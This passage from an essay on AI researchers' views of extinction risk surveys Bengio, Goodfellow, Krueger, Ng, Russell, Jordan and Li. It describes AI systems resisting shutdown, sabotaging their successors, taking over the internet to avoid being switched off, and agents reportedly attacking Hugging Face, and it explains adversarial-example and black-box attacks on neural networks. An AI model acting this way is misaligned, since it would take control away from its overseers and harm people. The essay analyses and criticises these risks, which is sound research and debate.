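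Bengio also thinks someone might build a dangerous AI on purpose. He told Obsolete that a small minority of people want machines that are smarter than us and have their own interests, and he would make it a crime to work towards building them. This danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment.

In the FAQ he suggests a way to put a number on the risk, assuming governments don't introduce relevant new rules. It needs four probabilities:

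- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford;
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic;
- C: if so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned;
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) × (1 − D). The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if the two are independent. Someone who answers 50%, 10%, 20% and 80% gets a risk of 2.8%. If they trust the defences only 50%, the risk rises to 7%. Two researchers can therefore agree about how soon superhuman AI will arrive and still get very different risk estimates.

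### LawZero and an AI that doesn't act

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports that LawZero's $30 million came from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Bengio's argument is about systems that pursue goals, so LawZero is trying to build a system without goals, which he calls Scientist AI.

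A Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and explain its reasoning. If you asked whether a new drug might damage the liver, it would give you a probability. It wouldn't try to please you or get the drug approved. Training a chatbot on people's ratings, by contrast, can reward it for flattery.

Bengio and colleagues described the design of Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system produces theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. An ordinary language model first learns to imitate what people write, including their lies. A Scientist AI should instead consider why they wrote it. For example, someone who writes that an investment is safe might be selling it.

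Such a system could help scientists and check what other AI systems do. For example, if an AI agent asked to delete a company's backups and the Scientist AI estimated a 30% chance of serious harm, the software would block the deletion because the company's limit is 1%.

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. In 2023 he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. Now he was very confident that researchers could build AI systems without hidden goals. Goldman attributes the change to a line of thinking Bengio had developed rather than to a single breakthrough. Bengio said that researchers could build such systems "in a reasonable number of years", but admitted that few others who focus on catastrophic risk share his view.

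There are several reasons to doubt Bengio's approach. 80,000 Hours (2026), introducing a podcast interview with him recorded in April, mentions critics who think that the approach would be less technically solid in practice and that it may arrive too late to matter because the leading systems are advancing so quickly. LawZero also has far less money than its competitors. Bengio estimates that $30 million pays for about 18 months of basic research, while The Next Web puts annual spending at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of billions.

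Bengio warned in a 2023 essay that people could easily turn a dialogue system into an agent that pursues goals. They could do the same with a Scientist AI. A short program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to make the program's owner rich, and carry out each answer. Bengio doesn't claim that good engineering will prevent such misuse. He told Goldman that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination", and he wants LawZero's board to help decide whom to work with and how to share the research.

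### Bengio since January 2026

In May 2026, four months after Bengio's optimistic remarks to Goldman, Fortune reported his warning of extinction by machines with "preservation goals" of their own (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He gave the interview in October 2025, as The Next Web points out, so the warning came before those remarks and does not show that he had become gloomy again.

The September paper is better evidence of what he thinks now. Its 22 authors also include Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Olson (2026) covered it for Axios on 28 September in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*.

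Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Better AI systems would do the work of more and faster researchers, who would build still better systems. But research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. To compare the two effects, they use a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

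Estimates for three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI would be progressing ten times faster than it does now within about a year and a half. But other things may well slow it. For example, researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if the tests have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data available suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. The paper calls the evidence on this point mixed.

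They also say that people who do less of the research themselves will have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the skill to fix them. A misaligned system could then sabotage its successors. Nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, which is one of the uses Bengio has in mind for Scientist AI. His optimism in January is consistent with the paper, because he can be confident that researchers are able to build a safe system and still fear that they won't have time.

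Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how far companies have automated their research, to develop ways to pace or pause that automation, and to prepare emergency plans. They don't call for an immediate halt. The paper hedges a good deal, as expected when people from OpenAI, Anthropic and LawZero have to agree on the text, so it can't be read as Bengio's personal forecast.

### Goodfellow's security research

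Goodfellow's main safety-related work is on how to fool neural networks. At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Goodfellow, Sutskever and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The paper showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify a picture. It called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, suggested a simple explanation, which is that many invisible changes to a picture add up. If a model multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, you can raise its score by making every pixel with a positive weight slightly brighter and every pixel with a negative weight slightly darker. If you change each of *n* pixels by ε, and the weights have an average size of *m*, the score rises by ε × *m* × *n*. With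 ε at 0.01 and *m* at 0.1, the score rises by 1 for a picture of 1,000 pixels and by 100 for a picture of 100,000 pixels.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that deep networks, though more complicated than linear models, behave enough like them to have the same weakness. Goodfellow and his co-authors calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect a network's error, then changed every pixel slightly in the direction that increased it. A network that had labelled a photo a panda with 58% confidence then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. In another test, a network that read handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered pictures wrong. Training it on altered pictures as well reduced this to 17.9%, which is still far too high for reading bank cheques.

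Attackers can fool a model without seeing inside it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Goodfellow and others sent pictures to an online image classifier, recorded its answers and trained their own model to copy it. They then made adversarial examples that fooled the copy, and the original misclassified 84% of them.

This research bears on Bengio's argument, though it isn't about extinction. The network, like the cat, had learned something other than what its trainers intended, and ordinary tests hadn't revealed it. The research also raises a problem for Scientist AI. If a neural network must approve a powerful agent's plans, the agent may find plans that the network wrongly scores as safe.

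### Goodfellow's jobs and statements

Goodfellow joined Google in 2014, moved to OpenAI in 2016 and went back to Google the next year. He became a director of machine learning at Apple in 2019. He left Apple in 2022 and joined DeepMind that summer. The Verge's Zoë Schiffer reported that he told his team Apple's return-to-office policy was one reason he was leaving.

Goodfellow's dated statements before 2023 are mostly about security. In February 2017 he and several colleagues wrote on OpenAI's blog that adversarial examples are a concrete AI safety problem that researchers can start on right away. That June he and Nicolas Papernot published *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. They explained that testing can find inputs on which a model fails, but can't prove there are no others. Bengio and Krueger now say much the same about superintelligence. In February 2018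 Goodfellow told MIT Technology Review that he hoped for big advances in security before the misuse of AI went too far.

In May 2023 Goodfellow signed the statement on extinction risk. The Center for AI Safety, which published it, said in its announcement that he and Bengio had co-written the standard textbook on deep learning. Goodfellow has given no well-known estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or how soon it could come.

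Goodfellow's signature shows that in 2023 he thought the risk of extinction deserved attention. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed too, so Goodfellow wasn't defying his employer. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%, so we can't tell whether Goodfellow and Bengio agree on the probability.

We can infer even less from his silence since then. He may think the risk is small, prefer to work on fusion, dislike publicity, or feel that Bengio is already making the case well enough. Bengio's silence before 2023 did reflect a lack of concern, but we know that only because he later said so. A count of teachers and students shouldn't list Goodfellow as unconcerned just because he rarely talks about the subject.

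### Krueger and his teacher

Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he learned about deep learning in 2012 from Hinton's online lectures. He realised, more than ten years before Hinton himself became alarmed, that it might lead to superintelligence within a few decades. He then went to Montreal to study under Bengio, arriving in 2013 according to *Diary of a Doomer*, his memoir of these arguments about AI risk. He was already worried about extinction and hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be. He found that hardly anyone was thinking about it, and that researchers feared for their careers if they brought it up.

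Bengio remembers it similarly. He told Obsolete that he supervised Krueger's master's degree before Aaron Courville took over for the doctorate. He said Krueger was very concerned about these questions, but he himself "didn't really pay too much attention". He thought the danger was too far off to do anything about, and he says GPT forced him to reassess.

Krueger, a former student of Bengio's, told the committee that he had talked about the risk at every chance he got for over a decade, and that he had seen more researchers become concerned. He didn't claim to have persuaded Bengio, but he said that he initiated the 2023 extinction statement, which Bengio signed.

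Krueger may still have had some effect. When ChatGPT arrived, Bengio already knew the argument and knew Krueger, who had thought about it for years. Krueger is one of fifteen people Bengio thanks at the end of his August 2023 essay. But Bengio had also read Russell's book, and in the essay he credits the book, not Krueger, with making him more aware of the risk. He doesn't mention Goodfellow there.

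Bengio and Krueger now agree that AI could cause human extinction, but Krueger believed it first, so he can't have learned it from Bengio. They disagree about what to do. Bengio expects a technical solution within a reasonable number of years. Krueger told the committee that we are unlikely to learn how to control superintelligence in the foreseeable future, however much is invested. He thinks superintelligence is about five years away if nobody acts, and he would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them if there is no less drastic way to stop it.

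## The public record of Ng, Jordan and Russell

In 2000 Ng and Russell published a paper about how a machine could work out what someone wants by watching what they do. Russell thinks that machines pursuing the wrong goal could cause human extinction, while Ng calls that science fiction. Jordan, who supervised Ng's doctorate, also thinks human-like AI gets far too much attention, though for different reasons than Ng.

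### Working out what someone wants

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses the reward and the program learns how to earn it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward from behaviour. Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for solving it. Ng and Russell saw it as a way to learn a skill from an expert, or to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is trying to achieve.

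Imagine an agent in a world with a limited number of situations, called states. In each state it picks an action, which takes it to another state, perhaps partly by chance. Suppose we see that it always picks the action a1. This is the best it can do if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0

- R is a list of the rewards for being in each state.
- P_a1 is a table of probabilities. Each row belongs to one state and gives the chances of moving from there to every other state after taking a1. P_a is the same table for action a.
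- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now.
- I is the identity matrix, which does for matrices what the number 1 does in ordinary multiplication, and ^(-1) means the inverse.

The product (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R is the total discounted reward an agent collects from each starting state if it takes a1 forever. Multiplying by P_a1 − P_a compares the states a1 leads to with those a leads to. The condition therefore requires that the agent cannot gain in any state by taking a once and then going back to a1.

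A world with two states, A and B, shows how little this tells us. Action a1 always leads to B, a2 always leads to A, and the agent always takes a1. If it starts in B, it stays there and collects R_B/(1 − γ) in total. If it starts in A, it collects R_A once and then moves to B, so its total is R_A + γR_B/(1 − γ). The first total minus the second is R_B − R_A, so the condition reduces to R_B ≥ R_A.

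We have learned only that the agent likes B at least as much as A. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B fit, but so do 0 and 1,000, or −100 and −99. Zero for both fits too, since an agent that doesn't care where it is may as well go to B. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that zero everywhere is always a solution but a useless one, because it makes every possible behaviour equally good. They also show that if any reward makes the observed behaviour strictly the best, infinitely many do, even if you count rewards that differ only in scale as the same. Watching for longer wouldn't help in the two-state world, because the agent would just keep going to B.

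Ng and Russell saw this ambiguity as a key issue and suggested ways to pick one reward from the many. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they looked for the reward that makes the observed action beat the next best one by as much as possible, with a cap on the size of rewards and a penalty for large ones. In the two-state world, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, a small penalty gives −1 for A and 1 for B, while a large penalty gives zero for both. The result therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which the programmer chooses, and the agent's behavior can't show whether that choice was right.

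### Ng and Abbeel teach machines by demonstration

Ng and his doctoral student Pieter Abbeel found a way to proceed despite the ambiguity. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and doesn't change lanes too often, but nobody can say exactly how much each of these matters. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but couldn't write down a reward for "driving well".

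They assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. The weights are unknown, but if the machine's driving has the same average features as the expert's, it gets the same score whatever the weights are. For example, if the expert never crashes and spends 80% of the time in the middle lane, a machine that does the same will score as well as the expert, however much weight the middle lane has.

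The algorithm starts with an arbitrary way of driving. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms everything tried so far by the widest margin, then trains the machine to do as well as possible under those weights. It stops when no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny advantage. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds, and that the machine ends up performing almost as well as the expert even if it never finds the expert's real reward.

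Their group at Stanford later taught model helicopters to flip and roll from recordings of a skilled pilot. Demonstrations are especially useful for this task because a program that starts by trying random actions will crash the helicopter on its first flight.

For this purpose it doesn't matter much that many rewards fit, because a machine can copy a good pilot in familiar conditions without identifying his reasons. The guarantee covers only the listed features, though. If a driver also cares about not splashing cyclists and nobody lists that, the machine may splash them. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss is small if the omitted features matter little, so it can be large if they matter a lot.

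### Russell's case for uncertain machines

Russell was interested in exactly the case where something important is missing from the list. His argument, which he set out for a general audience in *Human Compatible* (2019), goes roughly like this:

1. Developers give a machine an objective and make it good at achieving that objective.
2. People can't write down everything they care about, so the objective leaves something out. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat.
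3. If the machine is weak, people notice the mistake and correct it. A very capable machine will find ways to achieve the objective that nobody foresaw. It also has a reason to prevent corrections, because it can't achieve anything once someone has switched it off.
4. A machine therefore shouldn't have a fixed objective of its own. It should try to bring about what people want, and treat what they want as something it doesn't fully know.
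5. Such a machine would learn from what people do, ask before doing anything drastic, and let people switch it off.

The second step doesn't need a powerful machine. Russell's textbook describes a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, over and over.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a mathematical version of the fourth step. It describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The coauthors included Russell and Abbeel, who had by then moved to Berkeley.

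Plain inverse reinforcement learning is unsuitable here for two reasons. A robot that watches you make coffee every morning and adopts your reward would try to get coffee for itself rather than for you. The method also assumes that people do their task as efficiently as they can, as if no robot were there, which is often a bad way to teach one.

In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human, Anna, values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working for herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot can tell that she likes them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. So she does better by showing the robot what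 she wants than by making the two most valuable items herself.

The argument about the off switch is also a calculation. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to sell your old car. It estimates a 60% chance that you would be pleased, which is worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that you would hate it, which is worth −5. If it sells the car without telling you first, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If it tells you first and leaves you free to switch it off, you will stop the sale only if you don't want it, so its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better with a working off switch because you know whether you want the car sold and it doesn't.

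This stops working once the robot is sure you would be pleased, because it then gains nothing by waiting for you. The robot also has to trust your judgement. If you make the wrong choice 30% of the time, leaving the decision to you is worth 3.6 points, so the robot would do better to ignore you and sell the car. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), showed that such a robot may also resist being switched off if its programmers gave it the wrong starting beliefs about what people want.

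A deeper problem goes back to the paper with Ng. The condition for a1 assumes that the agent acts perfectly, which people don't. Someone who always goes to B may prefer B, or may prefer A and be bad at getting there. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that observation can't tell us which is true without some assumption about how people make mistakes. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either. So Russell's machine would still need its programmers to give it a decent model of human error in advance. That may be easier than writing down everything people value, but nobody has shown that it is easy.

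### Mars, and whether the worry is premature

In March 2015 Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said there could be killer robots in the far future. But he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that it was more as if we were planning to move the whole human race to Mars without thinking about what we would breathe when we got there. Companies are spending a fortune to build human-level AI, so it is odd for them to call it premature to ask what happens if they succeed.

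Russell had already answered the general claim in 2016, with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive. About two thirds said it would take more than 25 years. Etzioni treated this as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Russell had given that answer himself and was worried anyway, just as people worry about the climate decades from now.

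They also told the story of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This is one well-chosen case, and many technologies have arrived much later than enthusiasts predicted. But Russell's argument holds even if experts aren't usually wrong in this direction, as long as it is unwise to bet everything on their being right.

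Russell had this worry well before ChatGPT. Asked in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview in Estonian, whether he wished he had built safety into the foundations of his textbook by 2010, he replied that he should have done it as early as 1994. But his timeline has shortened a great deal. According to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he said in late 2026 that AGI was one to four years away. His 2016 answer was about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than AGI, so the two aren't quite comparable, but he can hardly have had such a short timeline in mind then.

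### Ng talks to Hinton and Bengio

Ng responded to the 2023 statement on extinction risk within a week or so in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (Ng, 2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter. He wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could lead to extinction. He accepted that AI could be biased or inaccurate, take people's jobs and concentrate power, but thought its benefits were much larger. He also felt an ethical duty to make sure he understood the argument, so he promised to talk to people who believed it.

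Ng then recorded conversations with Hinton and Bengio. He and Hinton agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a rough consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have on climate change. They also agreed that AI models understand the world. So Hinton's disagreement with Ng can't be over whether the models are already intelligent, which is his main dispute with LeCun. Ng and Bengio agreed that a good next step would be to describe concrete scenarios in which AI does serious harm.

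The talks didn't change Ng's mind. That autumn he wrote that he found the arguments for extinction frustratingly vague and that they amounted to "it could happen". He said he couldn't prove that AI won't wipe us out, any more than he could prove that our radio signals won't lead aliens here to do it. In another letter from the same period, quoted by VentureBeat, he said his greatest fear was that overhyped risks would lead to rules that suppress open-source AI and innovation. The disagreement seems to have stayed friendly. Ng posted a photo of himself at the party for Hinton's retirement from Google.

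Ng also ran a small test. He gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to cut carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause most emissions. He tried many wordings, but GPT-4 never called the function and instead suggested things like a climate publicity campaign. The result is reassuring about the old worry that a machine would interpret an instruction in an absurdly literal way. It is weaker evidence about Russell's third step, which concerns machines capable enough to get around the people correcting them, because GPT-4 was not that capable.

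Ng's complaint about vagueness is serious, because a danger that nobody can describe is hard to test for or prevent. Russell answered a similar complaint in September 2026. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says chimpanzees couldn't explain how people might drive them extinct, because they can't understand nuclear weapons.

On its own, this would justify fear of almost anything. Chess is a better comparison. If you play a grandmaster, you can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat you, but only because you know the grandmaster is trying to win. So Ng can reasonably ask why a machine would be working against us, which Russell's first three steps are meant to explain.

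### The aeroplane in both arguments

On 17 September 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026) notes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng's position had changed little since December 2023, when he told a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction were about one in 10 million over a century.

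In October, at a conference in New Delhi, he repeated his claim that companies promote the fear for their own gain, and expanded on his engineering argument. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he compared AI to aviation. Engineers can't control an aeroplane perfectly, but they have kept finding and fixing problems, and planes are now very safe. He said AI was in the middle of the same process. He saw the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a set of engineering problems, and gave OpenAI credit for taking the security of its agents more seriously afterwards.

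Russell had used the same comparison a few weeks earlier, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing down development of the most advanced AI. In his interview with NDTV, Russell said that merely slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier across the road that opens only for a company that has shown its system to be safe. He said that nobody can sell an aeroplane and put passengers in it until it meets safety requirements, and that the same goes for medicines.

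Ng and Russell are both right about aviation. Investigators learned from crashes, and regulators also refuse to certify planes that fail their tests. The two men disagree about whether people will be able to learn from AI failures in the same way. After a plane crash, engineers can study the wreckage and regulators can ground other planes. Finding and fixing problems works as long as someone is still able to fix them after each failure. In 2016 Dafoe and Russell described the danger as the "potential irreversibility" of deploying something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. Ng hasn't explained why the failures of a much more capable system would stay small enough to learn from. Russell can't point to an AI failure so far that people were unable to stop.

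Ng also says that it makes no sense to ascribe a soul to AI. Russell's argument doesn't rely on AI having one, and Dafoe and Russell wrote that the risk needn't come from a malevolent consciousness. Ng's other comparison was between AI and a hammer. If someone dents a wall with a hammer, we blame the person, and Ng wants people to be held similarly responsible for what their AI does. That is a good rule for lawsuits, and it stops companies from blaming a "rogue AI" for their own carelessness. But it doesn't help us estimate how likely the damage is, or whether anyone would survive it.

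Ng and Russell disagree more about how large the risk is than about how much risk is acceptable. Russell noted in February 2026 that European nuclear power plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Ng's estimate of one in 10 million a century is about a hundred times lower. If Ng is right, AI already meets the nuclear standard easily, and Russell's barrier could open now. But Ng hasn't shown how he reached his estimate, which nuclear engineers would have to do for theirs.

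Russell's arithmetic was off. He said that engineers at AI companies had told him they put the risk at 60 or 70%, and that the industry was therefore missing the target by "a factor of 10 to 50 million". Even certain doom would be only 10 million times the limit he quoted. A risk of 10% is a million times the limit, and 70% is 7 million times. These comparisons also mix a yearly risk with a total one. His point still holds if the engineers' guesses are anywhere near the truth.

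### What else Russell said in 2026

Russell told the same February meeting that companies build capable systems first and then try to make them safe afterwards. He said this can't work because training language models on huge amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe". A model that learns to imitate people can pick up human aims, such as looking after itself, that nobody wants a machine to have.

Russell blames governments more than executives. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports his view that the heads of the main companies would all like to disarm but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. Russell said governments that let companies gamble with everyone's lives were failing in their duty.

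He has described how people might gradually lose control to AI. In his example in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, an office worker teaches an AI system to do his job, others at every level do the same, and eventually the systems run the organisation. People who no longer do the thinking get worse at it, so they depend on the machines even more. This could happen without a hostile machine, and parts of it are easy to check, such as whether people lose skills they hand over to AI.

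His fast scenarios vary in quality. He told Mint's audience that an AI system might respond to an attempt to shut it down by taking over the internet, so that people could stop it only by wrecking their own supply chains. That scenario is at least recognisable as blackmail. He told NDTV that machines with a better grasp of physics might "turn off the sun for a few days", which would freeze everyone. This is impossible under known physics. Ng asked for concrete scenarios, and examples like this one probably confirm his low opinion of them.

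Russell still believes that AI systems should never be completely certain of their goals, and he told ERR Novaator that developers could stop chatbots from flattering people by building them this way. He also said that releasing powerful models for anyone to download could soon be like handing weapons to billions of people, because users can remove the safeguards. He wants chip makers to build locks into the hardware. Ng wants to protect freely downloadable models from regulation, so the two now disagree about a specific policy as well as about the distant future.

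### Jordan's objection to the goal

Jordan's *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018) opens with an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots around the baby's heart and said they raised the risk of Down syndrome to 1 in 20. A further test could confirm it, but had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the baby. Jordan found that the Down syndrome estimate came from a British study done ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine. The spots on the newer machine were probably just noise. The couple refused the test, and their daughter was born healthy.

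Jordan worked out that thousands of people must have received the same frightening news that day, and that some babies had died needlessly. The medical system had moved a statistic from one place to another without tracking where it came from. This could happen without an intelligent machine, and a more intelligent one might not have prevented it.

Jordan cares about this sort of danger. He calls the attempt to build a machine that thinks like a person "human-imitative AI". He separates it from tools that help people think, such as search engines, and from networks of data and machines that run things like transport and medicine. In an excerpt in Equitable Growth's *We call them “AI”, but that confuses and distracts us*, he writes that the idea of "an intelligence in silicon" to rival our own entertains and frightens us, and distracts us from the other two.

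He also thought it was a long way off. In a passage that Digital Scholarship quotes, he writes that success at imitating people has been limited and that we are "very far" from achieving it. The Institute (2021) quotes his forecast that computers wouldn't match people at abstract reasoning about real-world situations for the foreseeable future.

This forecast looks much shakier now. Russell told Mint's audience that an OpenAI system had solved 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics within days. Mathematics isn't the real world, so Jordan could say his forecast still holds. But it is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk of losing control of AI than it was in 2021.

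His main objection doesn't depend on the forecast. *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025) argues that developers are wrong to take the mind of a single person as their model of intelligence, because people are social animals and much of their intelligence comes from other people and from culture. A market, for example, can feed a city every day although nobody in it knows how the whole thing works. Jordan complains that engineers treat the effects on society as an afterthought. He wants them to combine machine learning with economics and to make social welfare part of the design.

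*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), which he wrote with Stephen Bates and two colleagues, uses drug trials to show what the economics adds. Suppose a regulator uses a statistical test that a worthless drug passes 5% of the time, and a trial costs $20 million. If approval is worth $200 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects a return of only $10 million, so it won't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected return is $50 million, and it will. The same test then lets through many more useless drugs. An engineer who studied only the test would miss this, because the problem depends on what the company knows and wants.

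### Ng and his supervisor

Ng and Jordan agree that talk of superhuman machines distracts from existing problems, and both see engineering as the answer. In his 2018 essay, Jordan called for a new engineering discipline and compared today's AI systems to the early bridges and buildings that fell down before civil engineering existed. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan’s article “Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”*, Grosz (2019) considered Jordan's most important point to be that these systems should be "built to work as claimed".

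But Ng is optimistic about AI as people build it today, while Jordan objects to how they build it. Ng believes engineers already have a method that works and will succeed if regulators don't stop them. Jordan thinks the necessary engineering discipline doesn't exist yet and that computer scientists can't create it without help from the social sciences.

Jordan is closer to Russell on when to think about the consequences. He doesn't want social effects left until later, and Russell says safety can't be added afterwards. They disagree about whose wishes a system should serve. Hadfield-Menell and Russell's game has one human and one robot, and they leave groups of people with conflicting aims for later work, whereas Jordan starts with the group. A machine that perfectly understood one drug company's wishes would make the problem with the trials worse.

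None of this shows that Ng got his scepticism from Jordan. Ng made his Mars remark three years before Jordan's essay, although Jordan was already complaining in 2014 about exaggerated claims that computers work like brains. Bengio also spent a year in Jordan's group, and he came to fear the AI risks that Ng dismisses. Jordan and Russell's jobs don't explain their disagreement either, since both were professors in the same Berkeley department for more than twenty years.

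## The public record of Li, her supervisors Perona and Koch, and her student Karpathy

Of Li's two supervisors at Caltech, Koch has written that AI will affect whether humankind has a future at all, while Perona talks about biased data and fair algorithms. Li's views on AI risk are much closer to Perona's. Her student Karpathy thinks people will probably lose control of AI gradually, and he now works on speeding up its development.

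### Li on tools and present harms

In *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* (MIT Technology Review, November 2023), Li explained why she was less worried about extinction than Hinton. She respected his view and thought people should discuss it, but she considered other risks "more pressing and urgent", such as misinformation, disruption to jobs, bias and invasions of privacy. She called these "catastrophic risks to society", so she might well tell a survey that AI could be catastrophic and mean something quite different from Hinton.

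The following May, she told a Bloomberg conference more bluntly that people were overhyping the risk of extinction and that it had been "blown out of control", according to Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*.

Li hasn't given a probability of extinction. Someone can put present harms first without giving one, but the probability matters a great deal. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive means about 80 million deaths on average, while Ng's estimate of one in 10 million means about 800. So someone who puts misinformation first probably thinks extinction is very unlikely, or that nobody can do anything useful about it yet.

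Li's main argument is that AI is a tool. In *AI is a tool, and its values are human values* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), she says that tools have no independent values, and that we should talk about humanity's future rather than AI's, just as nobody talks about the future of electricity. She feels low about that future when people act irresponsibly, misrepresent the technology, or use it to gain money and power.

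The claim that an AI system's aims come from people is hard to dispute as a point about responsibility, but it is less convincing as a reason to dismiss loss of control. Russell gives the example of a vacuum robot that dumps dirt on the floor so that it can clean it up again. The robot has no values except the reward a person wrote for it, and that person wrote the wrong reward. Russell and Bengio can therefore accept the claim and still fear that an AI system will do things nobody wanted.

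According to the Computer History Museum's *Fei-Fei Li Talks AI*, a report on a September 2024 event, Li also says that people who exaggerate existential harm forget that AI is a physical system that exists in data centres and is tied to human society. Data centres need electricity and repairs, which people can withhold. OpenAI stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But people have to notice the problem first and be willing to do without whatever else the data centre is running.

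Li proposes that public institutions test AI, and she uses ibuprofen as an example. Most people don't know how ibuprofen works, but they trust it because public and private researchers have studied it. She wants universities and government to play a similar role for AI, and complains that they can't afford the computing power. Russell also uses medicines as his model, but he emphasises that a company can't sell a drug that fails its tests. Li's proposal doesn't include such a rule, so a company could release a model despite a bad evaluation.

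### The California bill and the California report

Li opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was the best-known American attempt to regulate AI's extreme risks. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill.

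In an article for Fortune that August, Li wrote that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She feared that requiring a "kill switch" would lead companies to stop releasing models for anyone to download, and that university researchers, who depend on such models, would suffer most. She complained that the bill did nothing about bias and deepfakes.

Bengio replied in the same magazine that the bill required little and applied only to very expensive models. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which addresses much of the complaint about the kill switch. Li's worry about universities is harder to dismiss. No university would have trained a model costing $100 million, but many use models that companies give away, and companies that fear lawsuits may stop doing so.

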